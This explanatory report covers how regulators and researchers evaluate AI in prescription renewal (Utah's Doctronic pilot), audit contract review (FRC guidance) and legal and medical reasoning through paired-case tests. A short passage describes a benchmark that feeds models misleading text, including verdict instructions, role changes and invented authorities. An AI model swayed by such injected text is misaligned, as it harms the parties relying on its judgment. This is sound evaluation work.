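The drawback of supervised practice is that nobody controls which patients turn up. A resident could go a year without meeting a pregnant woman who takes lisinopril. Researchers sometimes send trained actors into clinics unannounced to get around this. A regulator could test a prescription renewal service in the same way, by having actors request renewals through the channel real patients use, with case details the regulator has chosen. Utah's agreement with Doctronic does not require such tests.

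### Utah's three phases

The Utah pilot works much like a residency for one activity, renewing prescriptions. According to *Utah's AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026), it covers 192 drugs for conditions such as hypertension, diabetes and depression. It excludes controlled substances, and the company, Doctronic, left out injectable drugs as a precaution. Doctronic has since lost permission to renew butalbital, a sedative in some headache tablets, and flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat.

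The agreement that the Utah Department of Commerce published has three phases:

| Phase | Renewals | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before the pharmacy receives it |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5 to 10 percent a month, afterwards |

If the system misses the pregnancy of the woman renewing lisinopril, a careful reviewer in phase one can stop the tablets before she gets them. In phase two, she may already have them by the time a reviewer catches the error. In phase three, there is at least a 90 percent chance that no physician will review her renewal unless somebody escalates it. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a check of only 10 percent of cases, in which case most of the review would end much sooner.

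Reviewing the first two phases is more like observing a resident than marking an exam. Besides the final answer, reviewers have to judge whether the system took an accurate history, screened properly for drug interactions, and asked and reasoned well about symptoms.

The system must pass a case to a physician when the case falls outside the guidelines, is too complex, contains conflicting information or suggests that the drug may be causing harm. It must also do so if a national prescription database shows a newer prescription with a different dose. Patients can request a physician at any point, and pharmacists can send back any renewal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that companies must treat an escalation as the tool working correctly and should gain nothing by escalating less.

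These rules work well when the system can detect gaps in its information, but a system that has overlooked a pregnancy won't escalate the renewal because of it. The patient or the pharmacist might still catch the mistake, but the patient may not know that lisinopril is dangerous in pregnancy, and the pharmacist may not know that she is pregnant. Reviewers therefore learn more from the renewals the system treated as routine than from the ones it escalated.

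### What 250 renewals would show

Each medication group now leaves phase one separately, once pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions in that group, and the state must still approve the move. This improves on the state's old rule, under which 250 reviews spread over nearly 200 drugs might have included one lisinopril renewal or none.

If the 250 cases in a group were independent and free of errors, they would support an error rate below about 1.2 percent, by the sample-size formula. But the new rule counts filled prescriptions, and in phase one a pharmacy fills only those that a physician has approved, so the count leaves out the cases in which a physician stopped the system. To estimate an error rate, the state has to count every renewal the system recommended. It can, because Doctronic's monthly reports must include how often physicians agreed with the system's approvals and denials.

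The prescriptions may not be independent either. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that many patients come straight back to renew a second or third drug. If the system misunderstood one patient's history, the same mistake could affect all three renewals. Three correct renewals for one healthy patient are also weaker evidence than one correct renewal for each of three patients.

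It also matters how broad a "medication group" is. The drug list in the agreement puts lisinopril in a cardiovascular class with atorvastatin, which lowers cholesterol. If the groups are that broad, 250 clean renewals might be mostly for cholesterol drugs.

The state's AI office says that the AI in its clinical pilots ordinarily has to agree with clinicians in a minimum percentage of cases before a pilot can advance. The Doctronic agreement sets no minimum. Even a 98 percent rate would not show how serious the disagreements were, because five wrong renewals for pregnant patients would count the same as five requests for a more recent blood test.

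### What the reviewers found

After about three months, the state had received two monthly reports and had not been told of any serious safety incident. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that Doctronic rated none of the disagreements between its system and the physicians higher than "minor-to-moderate risk". An outside team that tried to make the system misbehave found possible weaknesses, though the state thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

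The state published five months of results in May. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and escalated the other 28 percent. Physicians agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, in the remaining 9 percent. They considered 31 percent of the escalations too cautious. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has begun an independent review.

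A second physician reviewed the cases in which the first had asked for more information. In 97 percent of recommended renewals, at least one physician thought renewal was appropriate. But the second physician did not review the renewals that the first had approved, so the extra review could only raise the agreement rate. A fairer comparison would send a random sample from both groups to a second physician who did not know the first one's answer.

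The reviewers also judged whether renewal was appropriate *based on the information the AI had gathered*. If the system never asked about pregnancy and the patient never mentioned it, the system and both physicians could agree on a dangerous renewal. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that clinicians agreed with the system as often as with one another. This is good evidence that the system handles the information it has much as a clinician would, but weaker evidence that it gathers the right information.

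Before the pilot produced results, the state had cited company data showing more than 99 percent agreement with doctors, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions*. The figure appears to come from a company study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the system's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2 percent of cases and its leading diagnosis matched in 81 percent. Those patients had new complaints, so the study didn't test renewals, and the later figure of 91 percent is much more relevant.

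Doctronic's other founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where it was too cautious. Patients would benefit if this worked, since an unnecessary escalation can delay a drug they need. But a system that escalates less may also miss more. The agreement provides for regular updates and does not require the count of 250 to restart after them. A restart would still be sensible after a substantial change of this kind. Unlike a resident who has become more confident, an adjusted system is no longer the same one that supervisors watched, and it may behave differently in cases that nobody has rechecked.

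There is little evidence yet about what happened to patients afterwards. Doctronic must report any harm it becomes aware of, but the agreement does not require it to contact every patient some weeks later. Most measures of benefit are not due until later phases. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, has warned that companies may be able to change an accepted tool significantly with less scrutiny than it first received.

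### The board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board objected to the program on April 20, while physicians were still approving every renewal. In its letter, the board argued that a refill is a chance to adjust the dose, look for side effects and new interactions, and check that the drug still works. It said patients who keep refilling without assessment may remain on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years, and it asked the state to suspend the program immediately.

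The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that physician review already kept the pilot at the standard of care. They invited the board to examine the data, but reminded its members that their role was advisory and complained that the board had written its letter outside a public meeting. Pavelle told Axios that the company was taking part in the process as designed and that physicians would remain involved throughout.

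The state's answer was sound for phase one but did not settle what should happen after it. Doctronic had defended its plan by pointing to how clinicians often handle refills. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) similarly weighed the advantages of requiring access to the patient's existing medical record against the information that clinicians across the country routinely have when they renew prescriptions.

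In the five-month results, roughly a quarter of requests needed more than a routine approval in the reviewing physicians' judgment. That figure counts the justified escalations and the recommended renewals for which the first physician wanted more information. The results support the board's view that someone has to assess every request, and Doctronic's view that most requests are routine. They don't show whether the system does better than ordinary practice, because the agreement requires no comparison group of patients who renew in the usual way.

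On May 21 the board unanimously ratified its letter in a public meeting and voted to meet the AI office about how to regulate the pilots safely. The board and the office have since formed a working group. The state's slides list changes to the pilot, including stronger requirements on medical records and continuity of care, and outside checks of the data Doctronic reports. About seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in phase one. The federal Food and Drug Administration had signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

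Utah then expanded the program. Vaidya (2026) reported in October, in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, that the state had approved three more pilots, including acne treatment and postpartum physical therapy, that could eventually provide care plans and medications without human review. Outside evaluators will take part, according to *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026). Doctronic's initial 12-month term was also due to end in October, and continuing it requires a new decision by the state.

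### Proposals to license clinical AI

Several proposals would make this kind of trial a condition of getting a licence. One comes from Alon Bergman, a health policy researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, and the physicians Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel. Bergman told Penn LDI, the university's health economics institute, that an AI system would first have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three parts of the US medical licensing examination, and on any relevant specialty examinations. It would then work under supervision in a clinic, with human clinicians reviewing its cases, until it had performed adequately on a set number of patients. A new federal office would license it for defined tasks in that setting, for a year or two at a time.

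The exam would show little about how well a system attends to individual patients, since the leading models of 2025 already scored near the maximum on such exams. Most of the useful evidence would come from the supervised period. Tying the licence to one setting is a strength, because a rural clinic, for example, would learn how the system performs with its own patients. But the reviewers would need to check the history with the patient or in her records, or they could miss the same facts as Utah's reviewers.

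Eric Bressman, also at Penn, supports licensing but argues in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026) that passing a board-style exam is no longer a meaningful benchmark. He wants developers to measure invented facts, excessive agreement with users, brittleness and unpredictable variation before a system treats patients. For the lisinopril request, developers could send the same message repeatedly, or have the patient insist that her doctor has already approved the drug. Such tests would be a better entrance requirement than another multiple-choice exam, and Bergman's supervised period could follow them.

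The Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes the wider use of clinical AI, has drafted a model bill for states, *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026). The bill would give a company a two-year provisional licence, followed by a full licence if its system meets or exceeds "human benchmarks" and the agreed safety benchmarks. The company could apply for the full licence sooner. The state could, but need not, require physicians to review a fixed number of cases first. If the state did not decide on an application in time, usually within 90 days, the company could automatically get a temporary provisional licence by swearing that it met the insurance, safety and reporting requirements.

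Requiring a benchmark averaged over patients would produce little evidence about any one of them. The bill more usefully requires companies to keep a record of each version of their system for two years, so that an auditor can replay the logic behind a particular encounter. An auditor could then see whether the pregnancy reached the system and what the system did next. However, the requirement excludes components that the company cannot access, and the bill gives general-purpose language models as an example. For many AI systems, that would leave out the part that read the patient's message.

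The bill would also let patients with several chronic conditions use a provisional system despite limits on its location or number of patients, if a physician refers them and they consent. These patients may have the most to gain from easier access, but their drugs and diagnoses are also the most likely to interact, so a state that used this provision would have good reason to review their cases first.

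One long-term model in Utah's slides would combine federal evaluation of a system's training with a "digital residency" that the state monitors, followed by ordinary enforcement. But the State of Utah's *AI in Clinical Medicine*, which describes the medical board's work group, lists the lack of any framework for competency, scope or oversight among the gaps still to fill.

The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the boards that license US doctors, has formed a workgroup to draft recommendations or model guidelines for those boards. The workgroup will focus on AI systems that perform clinical functions with little or no direct supervision, and its subjects include patient assessment, documentation and the standard of care. The announcement does not commit the Federation to any particular evidence, such as an examination or a set number of supervised cases.

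In Public Citizen's *State Medical Boards Should Oppose AI-Enabled Prescription Renewal Systems*, eleven organisations urge the Federation to have boards oppose such systems until further review. They worry that physicians under pressure to work quickly will approve whatever the software recommends, and want records of when clinicians intervene or override the software. They also want a record, for each patient, of the information the system relied on, its recommendation and the clinician's response. If the woman in the lisinopril example received her 90 tablets, an investigator could use that record to find out whether the system ever received information about her pregnancy, and whether the physician who approved the renewal could have seen it.

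## When can an auditor rely on an AI tool's reading of a company's documents?

An auditor gives an opinion on a company's accounts as a whole, but the evidence comes from particular invoices, bank statements and contracts, most of them made by other people. No audit team has time to read ten thousand contracts, so it reads a sample. An AI tool can read all of them, but the team then has to decide how far to rely on the results.

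### What the auditor has to establish

Auditors need "sufficient appropriate audit evidence". The phrase appears in ISA 500, the international standard, and in AS 1105, the equivalent from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US-listed companies. Evidence is sufficient if there is enough of it, and appropriate if it is relevant and reliable. A shipping record may be reliable evidence that a wholesaler's tablets left the warehouse but weak evidence that the customer has to pay for them.

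Under another international standard, ISA 315, the auditor must understand the company and its environment well enough to identify where the accounts are most likely to be wrong. If the wholesaler's sales staff earn a bonus for reaching a December target, they have a reason to record January's sales early. An auditor who did not know about the bonus could read every contract correctly and still not think to check what the company shipped in the last week of the year.

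Auditors call a misstatement *material* if it could reasonably influence people who rely on the accounts, and that often depends on the size of the misstatement. A refund clause can therefore be a material fact about one sale, because it changes when the company may record the revenue, even if the amount involved is too small to affect the auditor's opinion.

### Checking someone else's reading

Suppose a junior auditor reports that a contract allows no returns. A senior colleague can check that conclusion against the clause the junior cited. This will show whether the junior invented or misread the clause, but not whether the junior left out another one. To find omissions, the senior has to start from the contract and check that everything important in it appears in the report.

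She can also read the contract herself, preferably before seeing the junior's answer. That would catch an overlooked clause, but not a second document that neither of them received. If there are too many contracts to read, she can take a sample, which may well miss a rare problem. Or she can check the report against what she knows about the company. If this customer has had a volume discount every year and the report doesn't mention one, she should ask why.

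All these checks also work on an AI tool's output, provided the tool cites its sources. Running the tool again is a poor substitute for redoing the work, because the tool may repeat its mistake. Under US standards for private-company audits, the audit file must also contain enough detail for an experienced auditor with no connection to the job to understand what the AI procedures were and how the team judged their output. According to CalCPA, California's society of accountants, a note that the team used an AI tool is not enough.

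### The British guidance

In March 2026 the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator, issued guidance on generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which takes several steps towards a goal with some independence. It was the first such guidance from any audit regulator, according to the FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026).

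The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) describes three ways a tool can damage an audit. One is that its output may be wrong, because a language model can invent, omit or distort information, reason badly or contradict itself. Another is that an auditor may misuse a correct output. For example, if a tool checks contracts for leases and summarises only those leases, an auditor who mistakes this for a summary of the whole contracts may miss other obligations in them.

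Third, the audit firm's own method may require too little work to meet auditing standards. Auditors used to test a sample of contracts, and a tool might cover all of them but provide weaker evidence about each one. The FRC allows this if the firm does not overstate what the tool's output proves and the audit as a whole still meets the standards.

The regulator attributes some wrong outputs to language models working "without true understanding of meaning, context or logic". The safeguards would make sense even if that is wrong. They fall into four groups:

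- *design*, such as splitting a task into steps, making the model cite its sources, and leaving arithmetic to ordinary software;
- *certification*, in which the firm tests the tool for a particular use, including on unusual cases and known weaknesses, before auditors rely on it;
- *staff education and governance*, meaning training and rules on when and how to use the tool;
- *human review and oversight* of the tool's output and, for agentic tools, of its intermediate steps.

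A firm can do less of one if it does more of another. In the FRC's first example, a tool summarises the minutes of board meetings, and the auditor still has to read the minutes. The imaginary firm considers building a more elaborate tool that would make this unnecessary, but doubts current models would be consistent enough. The FRC's second example, on contracts, gives the tool much more responsibility.

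### A contract-review tool, step by step

Auditors often test a sample of contracts to check that a company has recorded its revenue correctly. The tool in the FRC's example chooses the sample:

1. Software divides each contract into sections and labels them, so that the tool can cite them.
2. A language model, following a prompt that specialists wrote in advance, extracts passages that may indicate risk. Some need no interpretation, such as a refund term, a bonus, a contingent payment or an unusually long contract.
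3. Other passages need judgment, for instance on whether the customer gains control of the goods gradually or all at once. The model evaluates these using a separate prompt for each kind of risk.
4. Ordinary software turns the results into a risk score for each contract.
5. The auditor tests every contract with a score above a set threshold, and can see which risks the tool found in it.

The model is instructed to ask a human if it is unsure about a passage. Before release, the firm tests each prompt separately and then the whole tool, using contracts that vary in industry and wording.

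The auditor considers only whether the results as a whole fit what the team knows about the company, and nobody checks the score for each contract. The FRC reasons that the tool's accuracy in testing is therefore "a good proxy" for its accuracy in use. That is reasonable if the test contracts resemble this company's contracts, including the unusual ones.

### A letter that changes the sale

The example does not cover side agreements, which are a hard test for such a tool. Suppose a drug wholesaler whose financial year ends on 31 December delivers £3 million of blood-pressure tablets to a pharmacy chain on 20 December. The contract makes the sale final on delivery, but in a separate letter the wholesaler's sales director promises that the chain may return unsold tablets and need not pay for any until it sells them.

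Under IFRS 15, the international standard on revenue, a company records a sale when the customer gains control of the goods. The letter makes this delivery look like *consignment*, where the seller owns the goods until the shop sells them. If it is, the wholesaler should record revenue only as the chain sells the tablets, so most of the £3 million probably belongs in the following year.

Even if the auditor uploads the letter with the other files and the tool reads every word correctly, the tool can miss the problem because it scores each document separately. Suppose, for illustration, that it gives two points each for a bonus, a refund term and a contingent payment, and one point for a long contract, then selects any document that scores above four. The contract is long and includes a bonus, so it scores three. The letter contains a refund term and a contingent payment, so it scores four.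 The tool selects neither, although together they would score seven.

Elsewhere in its guidance, the FRC warns about the same mistake in a tool that checks a company's controls one at a time and misses how they depend on one another. The FRC's board-minutes tool has a step that looks for themes across all the meetings. The contract tool needs a similar step that groups everything about one customer before scoring it. Lowering the threshold to three would also select the letter, but it could bring in thousands of ordinary contracts.

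A worse case is one in which the letter exists only in the sales director's email, so the tool never receives it. Different checks work in the two cases:

| Check | Letter among the uploaded files | Letter only in an email |
|---|---|---|
| Trace the contract's score to the clauses cited | misses it | misses it |
| Run the tool again | probably misses it | misses it |
| Have a second auditor read the contract alone | misses it | misses it |
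| Have a second auditor read the customer's whole file | should catch it | misses it |
| Test the tool beforehand on contracts with side letters | should expose the design fault | misses it |
| Ask the customer to confirm all the terms | catches it if the reply is honest | catches it if the reply is honest |
| Check payments and returns after the year end | may catch it | may catch it |

Asking the customer works in both cases because the evidence comes from outside the company's files. Auditors already do this when they suspect fraud, and they can ask specifically whether a side agreement exists. Asking fails if the chain's buyer is complicit. Later payments and returns are harder to disguise, but the auditor may sign the opinion before the chain sends anything back.

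A random sample of the contracts that the tool scored low is worth taking, but it is unlikely to find a single letter. If the auditor picks 60 out of roughly 10,000 contracts, the chance of including this one is about 0.6 percent. Having the tool refer uncertain cases to a person won't catch the letter either, because the tool flags neither the contract nor the letter as uncertain.

The remaining check is the auditor's understanding of the company. An auditor who knows that this chain normally buys £500,000 of tablets a month would wonder why it bought six months' supply just before the year end. She would notice this only by looking at the sales figures, because the tool's list of risky contracts would seem reasonable. The FRC asks auditors to stay alert, while testing the selected contracts, for signs that the others are riskier than the tool rated them. If they find a side letter to one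 customer, they should ask about the other customers too.

### How banks test their models

Banks have a longer history of testing models used for consequential judgments, such as predicting which borrowers will repay. In 2011 US regulators issued guidance on this, which the Federal Reserve called SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and the two other main federal bank regulators replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The new guidance is not binding, and the regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

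Validation includes examining a model's *conceptual soundness*, meaning whether its design, assumptions and data suit its purpose. For the contract tool, a validator would ask why separate scores should reveal an agreement spread over two documents. Asking this could expose the fault before anyone ran a test. For models whose theory is hard to examine, the regulators suggest other evidence, such as comparison with other models.

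*Outcomes analysis* compares a model's outputs with what happened. A bank can do this with loans, because it eventually learns who repaid. This is harder for an audit firm, because a side letter that nobody finds looks the same as no side letter. The firm can compare the tool's scores with later returns and unpaid invoices. It can also create cases with known answers by planting side letters in test files or having experienced auditors read some customers' files in full.

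Banks also need what the regulators call *effective challenge*, from experts who know the subject, are independent enough to be objective and have enough influence to get a model changed. The FRC puts more emphasis on the tool's builders working closely with audit specialists. That should produce better prompts, but specialists who helped choose the risk indicators may be slow to notice that one is missing. A firm would benefit from having someone else try to get a side letter past the tool.

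The new banking guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which the Federal Reserve describes as "novel and rapidly evolving", so it would not cover a bank's version of the contract tool. In the autumn, one of the three regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, gave its examiners a separate framework for such systems. The OCC (2026) calls them "Super Intelligence", following an executive order of that October, but the term covers ordinary AI. The framework suggests stricter controls where a failure would do more harm, so a basic program that can make payments may need closer supervision than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. By that standard, the contract tool deserves closer attention than the board-minutes tool, because its errors determine which contracts go unread.

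### Is human review enough?

There is a reasonable case for relying on the auditor who reviews the output. Partners in audit firms have always signed opinions on juniors' work without redoing all of it, and the output of a tool that cites a clause for every finding is easier to check than a tired junior's work. Without a tool, a team that tests a random 60 of 10,000 contracts leaves 9,940 unread, so a tool that found even half of the unusual ones would be a great improvement. The FRC similarly accepts that a firm may tolerate more faulty outputs if the overall risk of a wrong audit opinion falls.

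The main objection is *automation bias*, people's tendency to trust a machine's output even when they have reason to doubt it. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, people performed a simulated flying task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. Those with the aid were more likely to miss events that it didn't flag. An auditor would make the same kind of error by overlooking a side letter that was missing from the tool's results.

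Experience only partly protects people from being misled by an AI tool's mistakes. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced group classified about 80 percent correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were 82 and 46 percent. The effect could be smaller or larger in auditing, which is a different task. But the radiologists could see the whole image, while an auditor looking at a list of risky contracts does not see the contracts left off it.

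In ICAEW's *How helpful is FRC’s guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026), Daniel Clark, who chairs the technology faculty board at the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales, complains that automation bias is "buried in just a single paragraph" of the guidance. The regulator mentions it in several places, but mostly to tell firms to make staff aware of it. I doubt that a warning does much for someone who has already checked 200 correct results that day.

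Changing the order of work seems more promising. The FRC suggests that reviewers may form an independent view to compare with the tool's output, and they can do that best before they see it. For the contract tool, an auditor could read a few customers' complete files without knowing the scores. The firm could also occasionally add known side letters to the work and count how many the reviewers catch, to measure how often the tool and the reviewer together miss errors.

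Such measurements would be more useful than most of what regulators have published about the tools. The FRC's guidance contains no accuracy figures, and the firm in its examples is hypothetical. The AI-related faults that CalCPA describes from PCAOB inspections mainly concern documentation, which an inspector can fault even if the AI was right. Firms used AI to pick out suspicious accounting entries without recording how they had calibrated it, what data it used or how they judged its false alarms.

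Inspections also take time to catch up. DataSnipper, which sells audit software, attributes the delay partly to a one-year lag and partly to firms' early use of generative AI for office tasks instead of audit tests. It reports that the UK regulator planned to review eight large firms' use of generative AI later in 2026.

### What regulators had added by late 2026

PCAOB amendments that apply in full to audits of 2026 accounts require auditors to evaluate the relevance and reliability of information they obtain or process with technology-based tools. When auditors use such tools to test individual items, they must investigate the items the analysis identifies. CalCPA notes that the amendments do not deal with AI specifically. The duty to investigate also does little to help with the wholesaler's letter, which the tool never identified, so the auditor still has to rely on the older requirement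 to obtain enough evidence.

In June the PCAOB set up a process for firms to ask it for guidance (Hagy 2026, *PCAOB sets up firm consultation process*). As of November, its staff planned to write guidance on how companies and auditors use "super intelligence" but had not issued it (PCAOB, *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*). Some people in the profession fear that more rules could backfire, and one PCAOB board member warned that if inspectors demand exhaustive records of how a model works, firms may find it cheaper to go back to testing samples by hand.

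The American Institute of CPAs, whose standards cover audits of private US companies, published a practice aid in October. Bacudo (2026) explains in *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* that the aid deals separately with AI in a company's own financial reporting and AI in the auditor's work. Both uses could occur in the same audit. If the wholesaler used a language model to summarise its contracts and the model left out a right of return, an auditor's tool that read the summaries could miss it too.

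British accountancy bodies issued a draft ethics statement in June that advises members to validate all of an AI tool's inputs and outputs, according to ACCA's *AI-related risks in audit*. An auditor who followed this advice literally would have to read all ten thousand contracts, which would defeat the purpose of the tool. The FRC's approach of matching the amount of checking to the tool and its use is more practical, though it leaves firms to decide how much checking is enough.

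The PCAOB is also considering changes to its fraud standard, partly because of new technology. For side letters, that project may matter more than guidance on AI, because the auditor's software can't read a letter that a sales director has hidden from the auditor.

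## Does the answer change when a fact that matters changes, and only then?

An examiner can test whether a system responds to a fact in the file by changing that fact and comparing the answers. The system can't respond to information that isn't in the file, such as a letter that was never given to an audit tool.

An accuracy score can't show whether answers change only when a relevant fact does. A program that approves every request unread is still right about the routine ones, and a steady score can hide changes in individual answers. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), researchers asked language models 17 questions about each of 30 contracts. When they asked the questions one at a time instead of all together, a small model called Qwen-3.5-4B changed 87 of its 510 answers, about one in six, but its number of correct answers fell only from 399 to 395. Grouping the questions differently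 doesn't change what a contract says, so those 87 answers depended on something irrelevant or on chance.

### How a paired-case test works

An examiner could run a paired-case test on a lisinopril renewal service like this:

1. Choose a routine request. The patient gives her dose, says she feels well, asks for a 90-day supply and names a pharmacy. The right answer is to renew.
2. Make a copy with one material edit. Near the end, the patient adds, "I'm nine weeks pregnant."
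3. Make another copy with one immaterial edit. In the same place, the patient adds, "I'm nine weeks into a new job."
4. Have doctors decide the right answer to each version before anyone runs the system. Here they would hold the renewal for the pregnancy and allow it for the new job.
5. Give the system each version in a fresh conversation, repeat this several times, and compare the answers.

The two added sentences are deliberately similar. If the immaterial edit only changed the pharmacy's name, a system that holds every message with an extra sentence would appear to be responding to the pregnancy.

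Two measures summarise the results. Write *f*(*x*) for the system's answer to the original file *x*. Let *u* be the copy with the immaterial edit, *m* the copy with the material edit, and *y* the right answer to *m*. Then:

*Invariance* = the share of files for which *f*(*u*) = *f*(*x*)

*Correct change* = the share of files for which *f*(*x*) ≠ *y* and *f*(*m*) = *y*

An examiner needs to measure both invariance and correct change. A service that renews every prescription, or holds every one, has perfect invariance but scores zero for correct change because its answer never changes. A service that tossed a coin to decide whether to renew or hold would score about 50 percent for invariance and 25 percent for correct change. A service also gets full credit for invariance when it repeats a wrong answer, so the examiner should report accuracy on the original files too.

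### Three systems with the same accuracy

Suppose three renewal systems each score 95 percent on an ordinary test of 100 requests, in which five patients mention that they are pregnant and five others add a harmless remark. System A ignores everything except the standard details, so it renews all 100 requests and is wrong about the five pregnant patients. System B holds every message that contains an extra sentence, so it catches the five pregnancies but also holds the five requests with harmless remarks. System C reads the extra sentences correctly but can't make out five faint pill-bottle labels, so it holds those routine requests.

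The examiner then takes 40 routine requests that all three systems renew correctly and makes both edits to each one:

| System | Ordinary accuracy | Invariance | Correct change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, which ignores every edit | 95% | 40 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| B, which reacts to every edit | 95% | 0 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| C, which reacts only to material edits | 95% | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

An examiner who averaged the two measures would give A and B the same score, 50 percent, even though A would send a pregnant woman a 90-day supply of lisinopril and B would refer a healthy woman with a new job to a doctor she doesn't need. C is clearly the best of the three, but 40 correct answers in a row are evidence only that its failure rate is below about 7 percent on edits like these.

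A pair can also show whether an answer depends on the facts of the case in dispute. In the patient's lawsuit, the opponent could give the AI system her real file, in which she stops the tablets at week ten, and a copy in which she finishes the bottle. If the system names lisinopril as the cause with equal confidence in both reports, its conclusion does not depend on when she stopped.

### Allowing for chance

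An answer can also change for no good reason. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) tested whether small language models use the legal authorities in a case. It replaced the authority with a different one and counted how often the verdict changed, then repeated the test with a meaningless placeholder as a check. The placeholder alone changed between 10 and 52 percent of verdicts, depending on the model and the court, with 30 cases in each group. On US Supreme Court cases, real authorities changed more verdicts than the placeholder for four of the five models. On European Court of Human Rights cases, the results were mixed.

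Without that check, a model that changed 40 percent of its verdicts would have seemed to be reading the authorities closely. An examiner of a renewal service should likewise run the unchanged request many times. If the service gives two different answers to the same message 10 percent of the time, 90 percent invariance is the best anyone could expect when the patient's job changes, and the changed answers come from the service's inconsistency rather than the new job.

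### Criminal cases

The fullest legal test of both kinds of edit comes from Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Changes Matter?* They gave systems the facts of Chinese criminal cases and asked which articles of the criminal code applied. A material edit might turn an intentional act into a negligent one, or add that the suspect surrendered voluntarily. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced, had these results:

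| Measure | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|
| Change alignment | 0.743 |
| Statute correctness | 0.691 |
| Invariance | 0.057 |

The model appears to change its answer in about three-quarters of the cases where it should, and to keep it in only 6 percent of the cases where it should, but neither conclusion is quite right.

The paper's formula for *change alignment* counts any change after a material edit, right or wrong. If an edit turns a theft into a fraud and the model switches from theft to arson, the model still gets full credit. An appendix defines the measure differently, as an average score on the cases whose answer should change, so it is hard to know what the 0.743 represents. *Statute correctness* is more useful because the model must name exactly the right set of articles for the edited case, which GPT-5.2 did 69 percent of the time. But this measure doesn't account for the model's first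 answer, so the rate of correct change is at most 69 percent.

The invariance figure comes from a separate and much harsher test. The researchers added text meant to mislead the model, rather than changing an ordinary immaterial fact such as the defendant's home town. The additions included citations of an invented legal authority, instructions to reach a particular verdict, new roles for the model and imitations of the format of a finished answer. The researchers checked whether the model still named exactly the same set of articles. Cases in the two collections they used involve about five articles each, so a model that kept the main charge and added one minor provision would count as having changed its answer. LexGuard, the researchers' own system, named the exact set in only 5 to 12 percent of these cases before any misleading text was added.

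The figure of 0.057 suggests that anyone who can add text to a file can easily disturb GPT-5.2's list of articles, though it does not show that the model would convict someone of a different crime because of his home town. This matters in court because each side adds text to the file. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) found that altered legal references similarly misled models answering questions about European Union law, and that larger models were more prone to this than smaller ones. These errors are partly excusable, because a real ruling from a higher court would be material, and a model that cannot check whether a ruling exists has no basis for ignoring an invented one.

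LexGuard is designed to prevent such errors by dividing the work. One language model extracts facts and proposes articles for the prosecution, and another does the same for the defence. A logic program then checks whether the facts satisfy each article's conditions. Those conditions don't include the defendant's wealth or ethnicity, so neither can affect this last step. With GPT-5.2 as the underlying model, LexGuard raised statute correctness to 77 percent and invariance under attack to 26 percent. Invariance probably stayed low because language models still extract the facts, and misleading text can cause errors there before the logic program runs.

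### Warnings and diagnoses

The medical study closest to the lisinopril example is *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (2026). Its paired cases differ in a piece of patient information that determines whether a drug warning applies, and a model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both cases correctly. On average, models got credit for 20 percent of pairs. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, got credit for 48.3 percent.

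The models were worse at withdrawing a warning than at giving one. A renewal service with this flaw would catch a pregnancy but would also refuse lisinopril to a woman whose file shows that she is not pregnant. Wrongly refusing the drug is safer than missing a pregnancy, but an examiner who tested only files with a pregnancy added would overlook the error and might even mistake it for caution.

Diagnosis is harder to test in this way because there are many possible answers. In *MedEinst*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. They started with patients for whom two diseases were almost equally probable, then replaced the findings that pointed to the first disease with findings that pointed to the second. They left the rest of the case unchanged. A model that relied on the general picture to choose the first disease would get the altered case wrong.

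The table gives results for three leading models of 2025. The last three columns, which follow from the published rates, cover only the pairs whose first case the model diagnosed correctly:

| Model | First case right | Moved to the right diagnosis | Kept the old diagnosis | Gave another wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 29% | 52% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 20% | 61% | 19% |
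| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 29% | 43% | 28% |

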